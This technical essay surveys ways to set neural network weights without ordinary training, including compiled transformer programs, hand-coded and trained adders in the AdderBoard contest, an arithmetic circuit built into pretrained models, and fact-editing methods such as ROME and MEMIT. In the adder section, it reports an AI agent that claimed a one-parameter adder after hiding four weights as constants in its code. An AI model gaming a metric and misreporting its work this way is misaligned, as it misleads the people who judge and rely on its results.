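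They also prove that sampled ReLU networks can approximate any continuous function, and that matching a given network with one hidden layer takes at most six times as many nodes. These theorems guarantee that suitable pairs of points exist, but random sampling may not draw them.

Later work has mostly applied the method to scientific modelling or used it as a component. *Rapid training of Hamiltonian graph networks using random features* (2025) uses it to model physical systems, and *Data-driven Random-feature Approximation of Koopman Generators of Nonlinear Continuous-time Systems* (2026) applies it to systems that change continuously over time. *Random Feature Representation Boosting* (2025) uses the sampled features to build deep residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to the previous layer's output. *Neural network initialization with nonlinear characteristics and information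 on hierarchical features* (2025) uses the sampled weights as a starting point that gradient descent may improve.

None of these methods solves for the best hidden weights. *Revisiting Recursive Least Squares for Training Deep Neural Networks* (2021) tries to derive a least-squares formula for a hidden layer but fails, because the gradient there depends on the later layers and on the nonlinear function between them. It instead gives each hidden layer a substitute linear loss. Sampling does not need such a formula because it assumes that differences between pairs of examples point in useful directions. That may be reasonable for a smooth physical system, but the difference between two passages of text may not isolate anything as specific as which noun a pronoun refers to. Language models also use a loss based on probabilities, which has no closed-form solution even for the last layer.

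The least-squares formula gives the weights without testing a network, but someone still has to choose λ. *Statistical physics of deep learning* chooses it by measuring how well a few values work on validation data.

### Compiling a program into weights

An editor who knows an algorithm for the task can set the weights without data. In a transformer, each token has a vector, which is a list of numbers that the layers update. An attention layer copies information between positions, and a feedforward layer then calculates at each position separately.

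A person can write down every weight of a network that marks each b directly after an a, without using any training examples. Each token's vector starts with entries for "is an a", "is a b" and the token's position. The attention weights can give a very high score to the previous position and a low score to all others, so that each position copies the previous token's "is an a" entry into an empty slot. If p is that copied entry and c is the current token's "is a b" entry, a feedforward node that computes ReLU(p + c − 1) outputs 1 when both are 1, and 0 otherwise.

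Researchers have automated this work. *The New Compiler Stack* (2026), a survey of language models and compilers, traces the automation to RASP, a 2021 programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer, and Tracr, a 2023 compiler that translates RASP programs into weights. According to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), the compiler turns operations on single positions into feedforward weights and assigns each component to a layer. It also keeps the program's variables in separate directions of the vector so they don't interfere.

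*Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) uses Tracr to build two networks that detect an a followed by a b. One is compiled from a program that applies a single joint rule to the pair, and the other from a program that checks the two letters separately and combines the answers. The two networks gave the same output at all 98 positions when run on all 30 sequences of one to four letters.

For tasks like this, even the intermediate version of the repetition claim is false, because nobody has to define a loss or compute anything that could be used to recover a gradient. The feedback claim is also false, because the program already determines the weights. But the editor must know the algorithm beforehand.

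The network's required size depends on the program rather than on the amount of data. *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (2026) gives the required depth and a sufficient width for C-RASP, a related language limited to what real transformers can express. A program of depth k needs a transformer of depth k, and a width of about twice the number of variables in the program is enough.

If nobody knows the algorithm, a computer can search for a program instead of weights. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (2026) presents an automatic method that finds C-RASP programs from examples that should and shouldn't fit a pattern. According to the paper, training a GPT-2-style transformer on some of the same tasks can take several hours. The synthesis method is still a search guided by data, even if it needs no gradients.

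Compiled programs have so far been small. *The New Compiler Stack* lists the size of the programs and the range of operations as serious limitations.

### The smallest adder

Dimitris Papailiopoulos runs AdderBoard, a contest to build the smallest transformer that adds two 10-digit numbers. It allows a direct comparison of written and trained weights. The contest began when Papailiopoulos asked two AI coding tools, Claude Code and Codex, to train such a transformer. Claude Code's had 6,080 parameters (adjustable numbers), and Codex's had 1,644.

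An entry must answer at least 99 percent of 10,000 random addition problems correctly. It must use attention and generate the answer one digit at a time, feeding each digit back in. The surrounding code must be generic enough to run a different task with different weights, so the addition can't be done in ordinary Python. Parameters that share a value by design count once, and fixed position signals don't count.

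AdderBoard keeps separate lists for trained and hand-coded entries. Trained entries must get their weights from a general-purpose learning algorithm, while a person works out the weights of hand-coded entries. In April 2026 the smallest listed hand-coded adder had 10 parameters and the smallest listed trained one had 62, both with 100 percent accuracy. *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, 2026) had already reported a trained adder with 57 parameters, which wasn't yet on the list.

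Seven of the 21 hand-coded entries credit AI tools such as Codex, Claude Code and Gemini. The smallest of those seven has 33 parameters, and the six hand-coded entries smaller than that credit none. Twelve of the 19 trained entries credit AI tools, including the seven smallest. Entries that don't credit AI tools may still have used them.

Ganesan (2026), in *Infinity Machine*, later reported that an AI agent had built an adder with 5 parameters that solved all 10,010 test problems. Ganesan gives the previous record as 10 under strict counting, or a disputed 6. In another session the system reported a one-parameter adder after two and a half minutes, but the agent had only moved four weights into the program code as constants. Ganesan's agents can write and run their own search programs, so building the 5-parameter adder may have involved search.

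### How one adder carries

In *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition*, the user alexlitz explains the design of their hand-coded entry, which has 36 parameters. The network turns each number into a single quantity, adds the quantities and then reads off the digits of the sum, rather than working column by column with carries.

To line up the digits, the network needs the place value of each one. It gets these from ALiBi, a standard technique that lowers an attention score in proportion to distance. Attention converts scores into weights with an exponential function, so with a penalty of log 10 per position, each further position makes the attention weight ten times smaller. From the start of a number, the attention weights therefore fall like place values, from thousands to hundreds, tens and units. The start marker, the plus sign and the equals sign are 11 positions apart,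 and each resets the scale, so the place values match across both numbers and the answer.

The next layer multiplies each digit by its place value and combines the results. Attention can only compute averages, not sums, so this layer also computes one divided by the number of positions and scales the candidate answers by that factor. Digits the network has already written count as negative, so the running total is always the part of the answer still to be written.

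For each place, the network compares this remainder with every possible digit plus one half, times the place value, and picks the closest. In 58 + 67, the total is 125:

| Still to write | Place value | Closest candidate | Digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 100 | 1.5 × 100 = 150 | 1 |
| 25 | 10 | 2.5 × 10 = 25 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 4.5 and 5.5 are equally close | 5, after an adjustment |

The extra half makes the network round down at every place but the last, where alexlitz had to make it round up. The network has no separate step for carrying, because the 15 from 8 + 7 becomes part of the 125. But the whole sum has to fit into one number accurate to at least 11 digits. The usual 32-bit format holds only about seven, so the network uses double precision.

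Alexlitz doubts that gradient descent could learn this design, partly because its very large outputs would make training unstable. Zarechnev's trained adder works differently. It reads the digits in reverse order and uses two hidden nodes to detect carries from the input digits.

Still, much of that network's ability to add came from its designers. They placed the ten digits along a circular arc set by only three adjustable numbers, fixed the position signals in advance, and took a technique for the attention layer from a hand-coded adder. For a slightly larger version, filling most of the early training data with problems that have long carries raised the success rate from about one run in ten to three out of three.

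### Few parameters is not little computation

AdderBoard ranks entries by size, which depends on the counting rules. Alexlitz's network contains 95 non-zero numbers, but only 36 if numbers that just copy a value don't count. The computer does the same multiplications either way. A similar contest, described in Paradigm's *About the Addition Competition*, also counts frozen weights and most other stored numbers, so its results aren't comparable with AdderBoard's.

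We can't work out from the 10 or the 62 how much computation it took to find the weights. Zarechnev's final training run had 60,000 steps and took about five minutes on one graphics processor. Assuming 512 examples per step, with 34 tokens each, the 6N rule gives 3.6 × 10¹¹ FLOP for the whole run. The rule undercounts for such a tiny network, so ten times that is a safer estimate.

A language model with 100 billion weights uses about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP to produce one token. An AI agent of that size working out an adder's weights by reasoning would use more computation than this training run after about 20 tokens. Both approaches also involve failed attempts, and Zarechnev's design took nine research sessions. For networks this small, writing the weights is unlikely to save computation unless a person works them out.

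For larger networks, writing the weights could take less computation than training them. The fine-tuning run in the first section, for a network of 7 billion weights, takes as much computation as the same agent uses to produce 2 million tokens. An agent that wrote a short program and compiled it into the network would probably produce far fewer tokens than that.

### Arithmetic inside a language model

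*A CPU Inside an LLM* (Sah, 2026) applies this idea to two pretrained language models, IBM's Granite 4.2 3B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 4B. A compiler writes circuits for adding, subtracting and multiplying numbers of up to six digits directly into the weights, without gradient steps or training examples. In Granite, the compiler lengthens each token's vector from 2,560 numbers to 3,700 and builds the circuit in the new part. The circuit has 1.33 million non-zero weights, about 0.04 percent of the model's size.

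One obstacle is that these models rescale each token's vector before every layer, by a factor that is unavailable to the circuit and can vary more than 250-fold. Sah solves this by storing a reference value next to each number. If the circuit stores a 7 next to a 1 and the model shrinks them to 0.14 and 0.02, their ratio is still 7. A group of nodes with sensitivities spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale recovers this ratio.

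On 1,200 problems, the share of answers with the right whole number rose from 16 to 97 percent for Granite and from 47 to 99.5 percent for Qwen. Sah also fine-tuned the models on 12,800 examples, which raised the shares to only 42 and 62 percent, but this was a short run of 400 steps. Small networks can learn addition perfectly through training, so a longer or better-designed run might match the circuit. The comparison therefore doesn't show which method needs less computation.

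The arithmetic circuit could be written without feedback, but fitting it into Granite required some. A version of the circuit that wrote its answers one digit at a time lowered Granite's score on 60 school maths problems from 68 to 37 percent. In 18 of the 19 problems that Granite newly got wrong, the circuit had calculated correctly. Granite normally receives numbers in chunks of up to three digits, and it misread the separate digits. Writing the answers in the usual chunks fixed this. On the full set of 1,319 problems, Granite scored 73 percent before the edit and 74 percent after it.

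The results come from a single preprint by Sah, an independent researcher. The practical gain is modest, because a language model that can call a Python program can do exact arithmetic without any change to its weights. But the result is still a counterexample to the intermediate repetition claim, because a working language model got better at a useful task through weight edits made without computing a gradient.

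The models' ability to use language still came from ordinary training. Other people have written complete transformers by hand, but for much narrower tasks. *I made a transformer by hand (no training!)* describes setting every weight of a GPT-2-like network in an evening, and that network predicts one simple sequence. Alexlitz, who could hand-code an adder, admits to having no idea how to hand-code a network that writes poetry. A compiler can turn the rules of addition into weights because people can state those rules completely. Nobody can state a procedure for continuing arbitrary text, so the weights for that task still have to be learned from data.

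## Editing single facts by formula

A single fact is far easier to state than a procedure for writing text. Since 2022, researchers have built methods that take a sentence such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" and calculate a weight edit that makes a language model treat it as true. They often test these methods with false facts, because the model can't already know them. Nearly all the computation for a new fact goes into gradient descent, although the methods are famous for their formulas.

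### How ROME rewrites a fact

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). They tested it mainly on GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion weights in 48 layers.

The first step is to choose a layer to edit. Meng and colleagues ran the model on 1,000 statements that it could complete, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", where the next word is "Seattle". Then they added noise to the subject's name, which lowered the average probability of the right word from 27 to 8.5 percent. They repeated the noisy run many times, each time restoring the activations at one token and one layer to their noise-free values. Restoring a middle layer at the last token of the subject's name raised the average probability to 15 percent. Further tests pointed to the feedforward layers in the middle of the model, and ROME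 edits one of them.

A feedforward layer contains two weight matrices. The first turns a token's vector into a longer list of activations, and the second, W, turns that list into a vector that the layer adds to the token's own. ROME treats W as a lookup table in which the input k, the key, identifies the subject, and the output Wk, the value, holds the model's stored information about that subject.

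To get the key, ROME runs the model on about 20 short texts that end in "Eiffel Tower" and averages the input to W at the last token.

ROME then searches for a target value v*, an output that would make the model continue "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". It replaces the layer's output at that token with an adjustable vector and improves the vector by gradient descent for up to 20 steps. A second term in the loss keeps the model's continuation of "Eiffel Tower is a" close to the original, so that v* changes the tower's location without changing what kind of thing it is. The weights stay fixed during this search.

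Only the last step changes the weights:

W′ = W + (v* − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The first bracket is the gap between the target and the current output. Multiplying W′ by k cancels the fraction and leaves exactly v*. The matrix C is the average of kkᵀ over the keys that W receives on ordinary text. Meng and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 keys collected by running the model on Wikipedia articles. Many edits would send k to v*, and using C picks the one that changes the outputs for those ordinary keys the least, measured by squared error.

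### A two-by-two example

Let W be the identity matrix, which returns its input unchanged, and let C be the identity too. The key is (1, 0) and the target value is (0, 1). The gap is (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1), and the rest of the formula reduces to the row (1, 0). With each inner bracket as one row of a matrix:

ΔW = [[−1, 0], [1, 0]]

W′ = [[0, 0], [1, 1]]

The edited matrix sends (1, 0) to (0, 1), as intended. It still sends (0, 1) to (0, 1), so a fact with that key is unaffected. But the input (1, 1), which overlaps with the edited key, now gives (0, 2) instead of (1, 1).

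C can prevent this kind of damage. Suppose ordinary text produces only the keys (1, 0) and (1, 1), equally often. C is then proportional to [[2, 1], [1, 1]], and the formula gives a different edit:

W′ = [[0, 1], [1, 0]]

This matrix also sends (1, 0) to (0, 1), but it leaves the output for (1, 1) unchanged. It instead changes the output for (0, 1), a key that never occurs in the text.

### How much of ROME is a formula

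If W has 4,096 rows and 16,384 columns in the 7-billion-weight network from the first section, applying the formula takes about 8 × 10⁸ FLOP once C⁻¹ is available. Searching for v* takes about 1.7 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, some 200,000 times as much. The search runs 20 steps on 20 texts of 15 tokens each, or 6,000 tokens in total, and each token takes up to 4N FLOP for a forward pass and the half of a backward pass that computes gradients for activations. Collecting C takes another 1.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, but every later edit to the same layer can reuse it.

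Fine-tuning this one matrix on the same texts for the same number of steps would take about as much computation as the search for v*, so by this count ROME doesn't save any computation on the fact itself.

ROME also fits the intermediate version of the repetition claim, because it computes everything needed for a gradient. At the start of the search, gradient descent computes g, the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output at the subject token. That token's contribution to the gradient for W is gkᵀ, which would take only one multiplication because ROME already has k. If C is the identity, the final formula is one gradient step on the squared error ‖Wk − v*‖², with the learning rate that makes the updated W map k exactly to v*.

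The formula does save computation on protecting everything other than the edited fact. C condenses 100,000 keys into one matrix. Fine-tuning on the same 100,000 tokens at each of 20 steps would take 60 times as much computation as collecting C, and would have to be repeated for the next fact. In practice, fine-tuning would use a small sample at each step, so the saving is smaller. C also protects only the outputs of one matrix, whereas fine-tuning can protect the model's predictions.

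### Thousands of facts at once

ROME inserts one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to thousands of facts with a method called MEMIT. It places the keys of all the new facts side by side in a matrix K₁ and the gaps between targets and current outputs in a matrix R:

ΔW = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

C₀ is C multiplied by a number that sets how strongly to protect existing knowledge. As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains, ROME requires the new output to match the target exactly, while MEMIT minimises the combined error on old and new facts. If C₀ is the identity in the first small example, MEMIT moves the output for (1, 0) only halfway to the target, giving (½, ½).

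MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, it edits six layers in order and recalculates the keys before each one, because a change in one layer alters the input to the next.

Each new fact still needs its own target, which MEMIT finds with 25 steps of gradient descent. For 10,000 facts in GPT-J, finding the targets took 6.54 hours and inserting them took 0.90 hours. Meng and colleagues found the targets one at a time, and say that processing them in batches would be much faster.

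*AlphaEdit* (2024) restricts MEMIT's formula so that the edit stays in the null space of the existing keys, which is the set of directions those keys don't use. For example, if every existing key were a multiple of (0, 1), the edit [[a, 0], [b, 0]] would leave all their outputs unchanged for any a and b. Real keys usually point at least slightly in every direction, so AlphaEdit treats the directions they barely use as unused.

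The three methods are closely related. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses one loss with a weight on the new facts and a weight on the old ones. Minimising it gives MEMIT's formula. The result approaches a ROME-style exact edit as the weight on the new facts grows without limit, and it approaches AlphaEdit as the weight on the old facts grows without limit.

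### Turning a gradient into an edit

MEND, which Eric Mitchell and colleagues introduced in 2021, starts from the gradient that fine-tuning would use. For a single token, the gradient for a weight matrix is gkᵀ, the product of two short lists of numbers, g and k. In GPT-2 XL, a feedforward matrix has about 10 million weights, but g and k together have only 8,000 entries. MEND passes the two lists through a small network that returns altered versions, then multiplies these together to get the weight edit. The small network was trained on many example edits to produce changes that carry over to rewordings of a fact and leave other facts alone.

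MEND needs only one gradient per edit instead of 20 or more steps. Meng and colleagues report that networks like MEND's take on the order of 0.1 seconds per edit on GPT-2 XL, compared with about 2 seconds for ROME. But training MEND's small network takes hours to days. If it takes one day on the same machine, MEND saves time over ROME only after about 45,000 edits.

### Was the comparison with fine-tuning fair?

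The ROME paper compared these methods by inserting 7,500 false facts into GPT-2 XL, one at a time. For the new fact and its rewordings, the table gives the percentage of tests in which the model assigned a higher probability to the new answer than to the old one. For similar subjects, which the edit should not affect, it gives the percentage in which the original answer was still more probable.

| Method | New fact | Reworded | Similar subjects |
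|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a cap on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Fine-tuning inserted the facts as reliably as ROME but damaged similar ones. Limiting how much the weights could change reduced the damage, but the new facts then often failed to carry over to other wordings. MEND had trouble both preserving similar facts and carrying new ones over to other wordings. After Meng and colleagues used it to insert "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine", the model also generated text describing another physicist, Robert Millikan, as working in medicine.

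The MEMIT paper found a similar pattern with 10,000 facts in GPT-J. MEMIT scored 98.9 percent on the new facts and 73.7 percent on similar subjects. Fine-tuning scored 99.4 and 46.9 percent, and the fine-tuned model could no longer write normal text. But fine-tuning took 29 minutes, while MEMIT took more than seven hours. MEND took 98 seconds, but its edits had almost no effect with that many facts.

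Two papers from 2025 cast doubt on whether formulas had outperformed fine-tuning. *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation* (Gupta, Prateepamornkul et al., 2025) describes ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit as two-step fine-tuning. The first step uses gradient descent to find target activations, and the second uses a closed-form solution to fit the weights to them.

Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, argue that fine-tuning had looked weak because researchers implemented it badly. The usual code trained on one fact until the model had memorised it, moved on to the next and never came back, which Yang and colleagues call depth-first. Normal fine-tuning is breadth-first: it goes through the whole set of facts several times. They compared the two orders on 1,000 facts, using batches of one fact in both cases and keeping the other settings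 the same. For FT-M, one of four fine-tuning methods they tested, the percentages of correct answers on a standard question set called zsRE were:

| Model | New facts, depth-first | New facts, breadth-first | Reworded, depth-first | Reworded, breadth-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 75.3 | 99.7 | 67.2 | 91.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 41.1 | 100.0 | 24.6 | 83.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.7 | 99.8 | 34.6 | 77.6 |

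A second method, AdaLoRA, rose from 3.8 to 90.5 percent on Llama's new facts. The other two methods stayed near zero in either order. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the methods' design. One of the two trains only on the last token of each answer.

To see what went wrong, Yang and colleagues split the 1,000 facts into five groups. After depth-first training, Llama answered 96 percent of the last group correctly but only 51 percent of the first, because later facts had overwritten earlier ones. After breadth-first training, it answered at least 97 percent of every group correctly. The models still lost some general ability, but training on larger batches of facts recovered much of it.

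Yang and colleagues also tested fine-tuning Llama in 160 places, with five choices of weights in each of its 32 layers. Fine-tuning in nearly all of these places taught the model the facts almost perfectly. The choice of place mainly changed the side effects, and the second feedforward matrix in a late layer was usually a good choice. The first step of ROME may therefore find where a model reads a fact, but an editor doesn't have to write the new fact there.

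Yang and colleagues' final method combines breadth-first training, larger batches and a well-chosen layer. It beat the best competing methods by an average of 33.72 percent in editing success. In separate tests, it handled 100,000 edits and models with 72 billion weights, each about ten times the usual scale in this field. They report that the models kept their general abilities.

Breadth-first training has to revisit old facts, which adds computation when new facts arrive one at a time. Retraining on the full list after each of 100,000 new facts would take about 5 billion training examples, even with only one pass per run. Waiting for 1,000 new facts before each run reduces this to about 5 million. Yang and colleagues recommend collecting facts into small batches when users can tolerate the delay.

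### After thousands of edits

Editing by formula can also overwrite earlier facts. Suppose we add a second fact, with key (1, 1) and target (1, 0), to the edited matrix from the first small example, [[0, 0], [1, 1]]. With C as the identity, ROME's formula gives [[½, ½], [0, 0]]. This matrix is right for the second fact, but the first key, (1, 0), now gives (½, 0) instead of (0, 1). The matrix [[0, 1], [1, −1]] would have stored both facts exactly, but the second edit missed it because the formula had no record of the first edit.

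In real models the damage builds up. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) inserted facts into GPT-J one after another and found that both ROME and MEMIT increasingly altered other facts. ROME forgot almost three times as many of its earlier edits as MEMIT and was more likely to break the model with a single edit.

Gupta and colleagues found two causes. First, gradient descent over-optimizes the targets. Before editing, the models they tested gave facts they already predicted correctly an average probability of 39 to 52 percent, but GPT-2 XL gave facts inserted by AlphaEdit 98 percent. Second, the edited matrices grow. After 10,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, MEMIT had increased their norms more than tenfold, and AlphaEdit had doubled them. The output of the edited layers then outweighs that of the rest of the network.

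After those 10,000 edits, Llama gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one for only 49.7 percent of the facts edited with MEMIT, no better than chance, and for 72.7 percent of those edited with AlphaEdit. Stopping gradient descent as soon as the new answer became the most likely one raised AlphaEdit's score to 88.4 percent and also saved time. Gupta and colleagues combined early stopping with a penalty on growth, and report making 10,000 edits with no loss on six standard language tests.

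In 2026, Liu and colleagues derived an update rule that adds one fact at a time and proved that it always gives exactly the same weights as inserting all the facts in a single batch. This matters because, in their tests on Llama 3 8B, sequential editing with MEMIT or AlphaEdit failed after about 2,000 edits, while inserting 10,000 facts in a single batch still worked. Besides the original and current weights, the new rule requires storing only one matrix, a running total of kkᵀ over the old and new keys. They also derived an upper bound on how large the weights can become. The bound grows in proportion to the number of edits for plain MEMIT and logarithmically for methods that keep track of past keys, but it stays constant for the new rule. Rounding errors can still accumulate in practice.

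Yang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues found nearly the same solution, which is to fit all the facts together. The formula takes less computation than fine-tuning here, because fine-tuning must go back over the old facts, while the running total already contains everything the formula needs from them. The computation for each new fact therefore doesn't grow with the number of old ones. This works because, as in least squares, the loss is quadratic in the weights once the targets are known. Gradient descent still has to find a target for each new fact.

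Later fine-tuning can also erase inserted facts. In *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Wen and Zhang (2025) edited GPT-2 XL and then fine-tuned it on unrelated material. The model kept about 80 percent of a set of facts it had learned in pretraining, but generally a smaller share of the inserted ones. Facts inserted with ROME and MEMIT were retained least in three of the four kinds of fine-tuning. When Wen and Zhang fine-tuned only the layers after the 40th, far from the edit, the model retained the inserted facts as well as the pretrained ones.

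### Facts that follow from the edit

Some edits spread to related facts. After a ROME edit placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome, GPT-2 XL wrote that the tower stands across from St. Peter's Basilica. But the MEMIT paper notes that an edit works in only one direction, so teaching a model that Tim Cook is the CEO of Apple doesn't teach it that the CEO of Apple is Tim Cook.

Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, explain why edited models usually do badly on questions that combine the new fact with another. The loss for an edit covers only the sentence that states the fact. Many different settings of the weights make that sentence likely, but they lead to different answers about what follows from the fact. The details of the editing method determine which setting the edit produces.

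MEMIT's edits often interfere with other facts about the same subject. Ye and colleagues asked edited models a different question about the subject, such as who designed the Eiffel Tower after an edit to its location. In 70 to 75 percent of cases, the models ranked the inserted answer above the correct one. When the question was about a different subject but the same kind of fact, they did so in 18 to 21 percent of cases. The edit had tied the new answer to the subject's name more than to the fact.

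Ye and colleagues also found that edits spread much better in recent chat models. Such a model can recall the inserted fact, combine it with others and then answer, and the models that reasoned better made better use of the edits. But the edit still stores only one fact, so the model has to work out the consequences each time someone asks.

The usual tests for unwanted changes are not very reliable either. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, checked 2,000 of the zsRE questions that researchers use to see whether an edit has damaged other knowledge. Before any editing, Llama 3 8B's own answer agreed with the official one on only about 33 percent of them. On the rest, it still predicted 37.6 percent of the answer tokens correctly, because a token like "Massachusetts" makes "Institute of Technology" easy to guess. They recommend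 comparing the model's predictions before and after the edit instead. Small differences between methods on the older tests are therefore weak evidence of which method does less harm.

### From facts to abilities

None of these studies shows that an edit improved a general ability. In their tests of general abilities, an edit succeeds if the scores don't fall. Meng and colleagues state that the facts MEMIT handles don't include mathematical or procedural knowledge, or reasoning about space and time.

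The closest they came was an astronomy test in which they used MEMIT to insert the constellations of 289 stars into GPT-J, raising its accuracy on those stars from 53 to 86 percent. This made the model more useful to an amateur astronomer, but someone had to supply the answers. *CaseEdit* (2025) uses AlphaEdit's approach to target commonsense reasoning in small models, but it too deals with localized knowledge rather than reasoning in general. The arithmetic circuit in the previous section did give a language model a general skill, but its designer already knew the algorithm.

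All these methods require a specific input and the output the model should give for it, as in "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome." A goal such as "be better at algebra" specifies neither. An editor could take keys from thousands of solved algebra problems and put them into MEMIT's formula, but gradient descent would first have to find a target for each problem from its correct solution, so this would amount to fine-tuning a few layers on algebra problems.

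## Predicting what an edit will do without running the network

An editor with no formula for "better at algebra" could propose many edits, test each one, and keep the best. But testing 30 edits on a million tokens each takes as much computation as the first section's fine-tuning run. The editor could consider far more edits if predicting an edit's effect took less computation than testing it.

### Slope and curvature

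The standard prediction for a small edit uses the shape of the loss around the current weights:

ΔL ≈ g · Δθ + ½ ΔθᵀHΔθ

Here ΔL is the change in loss, g is the gradient, and H is the Hessian, a table of how fast each entry of the gradient changes as each weight changes. The first term approximates the loss as a straight slope, and the second corrects for its curvature.

Suppose there is one weight, the slope is −1 and the curvature is 10. The slope alone predicts that longer steps are always better, but the curvature soon cancels the gain:

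| Step | Change in loss predicted from the slope | Change with curvature included |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| 0.2 | −0.20 | 0 |
| 0.3 | −0.30 | +0.15 |

A step of 0.1 gains half of what the slope predicts, and a step of 0.3 makes the network worse.

Both g and H come from running the network on data, so this method also needs feedback, though it collects the feedback before choosing the edit. Finding g on a million tokens takes as much computation as three tests. After that, calculating g · Δθ for one edit to a network of 7 billion weights takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP, a millionth of the computation in one test. But among all edits of a given length, the one with the best predicted result points directly against the gradient, which makes it an ordinary training step.

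Curvature is harder to get because, for 7 billion weights, H has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, too many to store. An editor can find HΔθ for one edit by computing a second gradient a tiny distance along Δθ and comparing it with the first. That takes as much computation as three forward passes over the data, while testing the edit takes one. Including curvature therefore saves computation only if the editor has an approximation of H that it can reuse for many edits.

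### Predicting the effect of different training data

Influence functions apply the same local estimate to the weight change that retraining without a particular example would produce. Researchers use them to find the training examples that influenced a model's answer. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* traces them to robust statistics.

Retraining once for every example would give exact answers, but *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) notes that this usually takes far too much computation.

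If the model was trained on n examples, removing one of them changes the weights by roughly:

Δθ ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹ g₁

where g₁ is the gradient of the loss on the removed example. Suppose a one-weight model learns from the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 by minimising the average of ½(θ − x)². The best θ is their mean, 4. The curvature is 1 and the gradient for the example 10 is 4 − 10 = −6, so the formula predicts a change of −6/4, from 4 to 2.5. The true answer is 2, the mean of the remaining numbers. The formula is wrong because it assumes a tiny change in the data, and this change removes a quarter of it. With thousands of examples, this particular error almost disappears.

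Influence functions have other errors on neural networks, because the loss is not quadratic and nobody can compute H⁻¹ exactly at scale. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) lists the main successors to the original method. Some approximate the Hessian, some compress the gradients, and some track the weights through training instead of using only the final ones. Others retrain models on random subsets of the data and learn from the results, which requires much of the computation that influence functions were meant to avoid.

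The results for language models are mixed. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates only weakly matched what happened when researchers removed or reweighted the training examples. *Under the Influence* (2026) warns that a training example can score highly because it shares with the question a feature that merely tends to occur alongside the one under study. Checking the estimates also takes a lot of computation. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, validation by retraining took about 5,700 GPU-hours.

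Influence functions also take a lot of computation when the training set is large. Scoring every example in the first section's pretraining run would mean computing a gradient for each one, which takes about as much computation as the pretraining itself. Researchers can reduce this by scoring only a shortlist of examples, or they can store compressed gradients and reuse them for many questions.

### Reading accuracy from the weights

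Another approach is to train a second network, or a simpler statistical model, to predict a network's accuracy from its weights. *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (Unterthiner et al., 2020) did this with 120,000 small convolutional networks trained on four datasets. Predictions based on simple statistics of the weights explained more than 98 percent of the variance in accuracy (R² above 0.98). The predictors could also rank networks trained on a dataset that was absent from the predictors' own training data.

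Even a predictor with an R² of 0.98 is too imprecise to judge many edits. Its typical error is about 14 percent of the standard deviation in accuracy across networks. If that standard deviation were 10 percentage points, the error would be 1.4 points, which is more than many worthwhile edits would gain. Simple statistics can also fail to reflect an edit's effect at all. Swapping the output weights for "cat" and "dog" in an image classifier leaves the layer's mean and variance unchanged, but makes the network label cats as dogs and dogs as cats.

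A predictor that reads individual weights could detect the swap, but it might also give different predictions for equivalent networks. Exchanging two hidden nodes, along with all their connections, changes the list of weights but not what the network computes. A layer of only ten nodes has 3.6 million equivalent orderings. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes later predictors that handle this by treating the network as a graph or by using designs whose output doesn't depend on the order of the nodes.

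Han and colleagues also describe probing methods, which avoid the problem by running the network on a few inputs and reading its outputs. In *Deep Linear Probe Generators for Weight Space Learning*, Kahana and colleagues used training to choose those inputs. They report better predictions than the leading methods that read weights, with 30 to 1,000 times less computation. So even for predicting accuracy, running the network a few times can work better than reading its weights.

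All these predictors learn from networks whose accuracy someone has already measured. They still need those measurements, but one set, made in advance, can serve many predictions.

### Calculating an average without sampling

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, is trying to calculate a network's average behaviour from its weights. The usual way to find this average is to run the network on random inputs. ARC instead starts with a description of all possible inputs and works out how each layer transforms it.

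For a single ReLU node whose input follows a standard normal distribution, a formula gives the average output as 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Estimating this average by sampling would take about 21,000 random inputs for a typical error of 1 percent. A node in the next layer adds up many such outputs, so in a wide network its input is again close to normal, and a similar calculation gives its average output.

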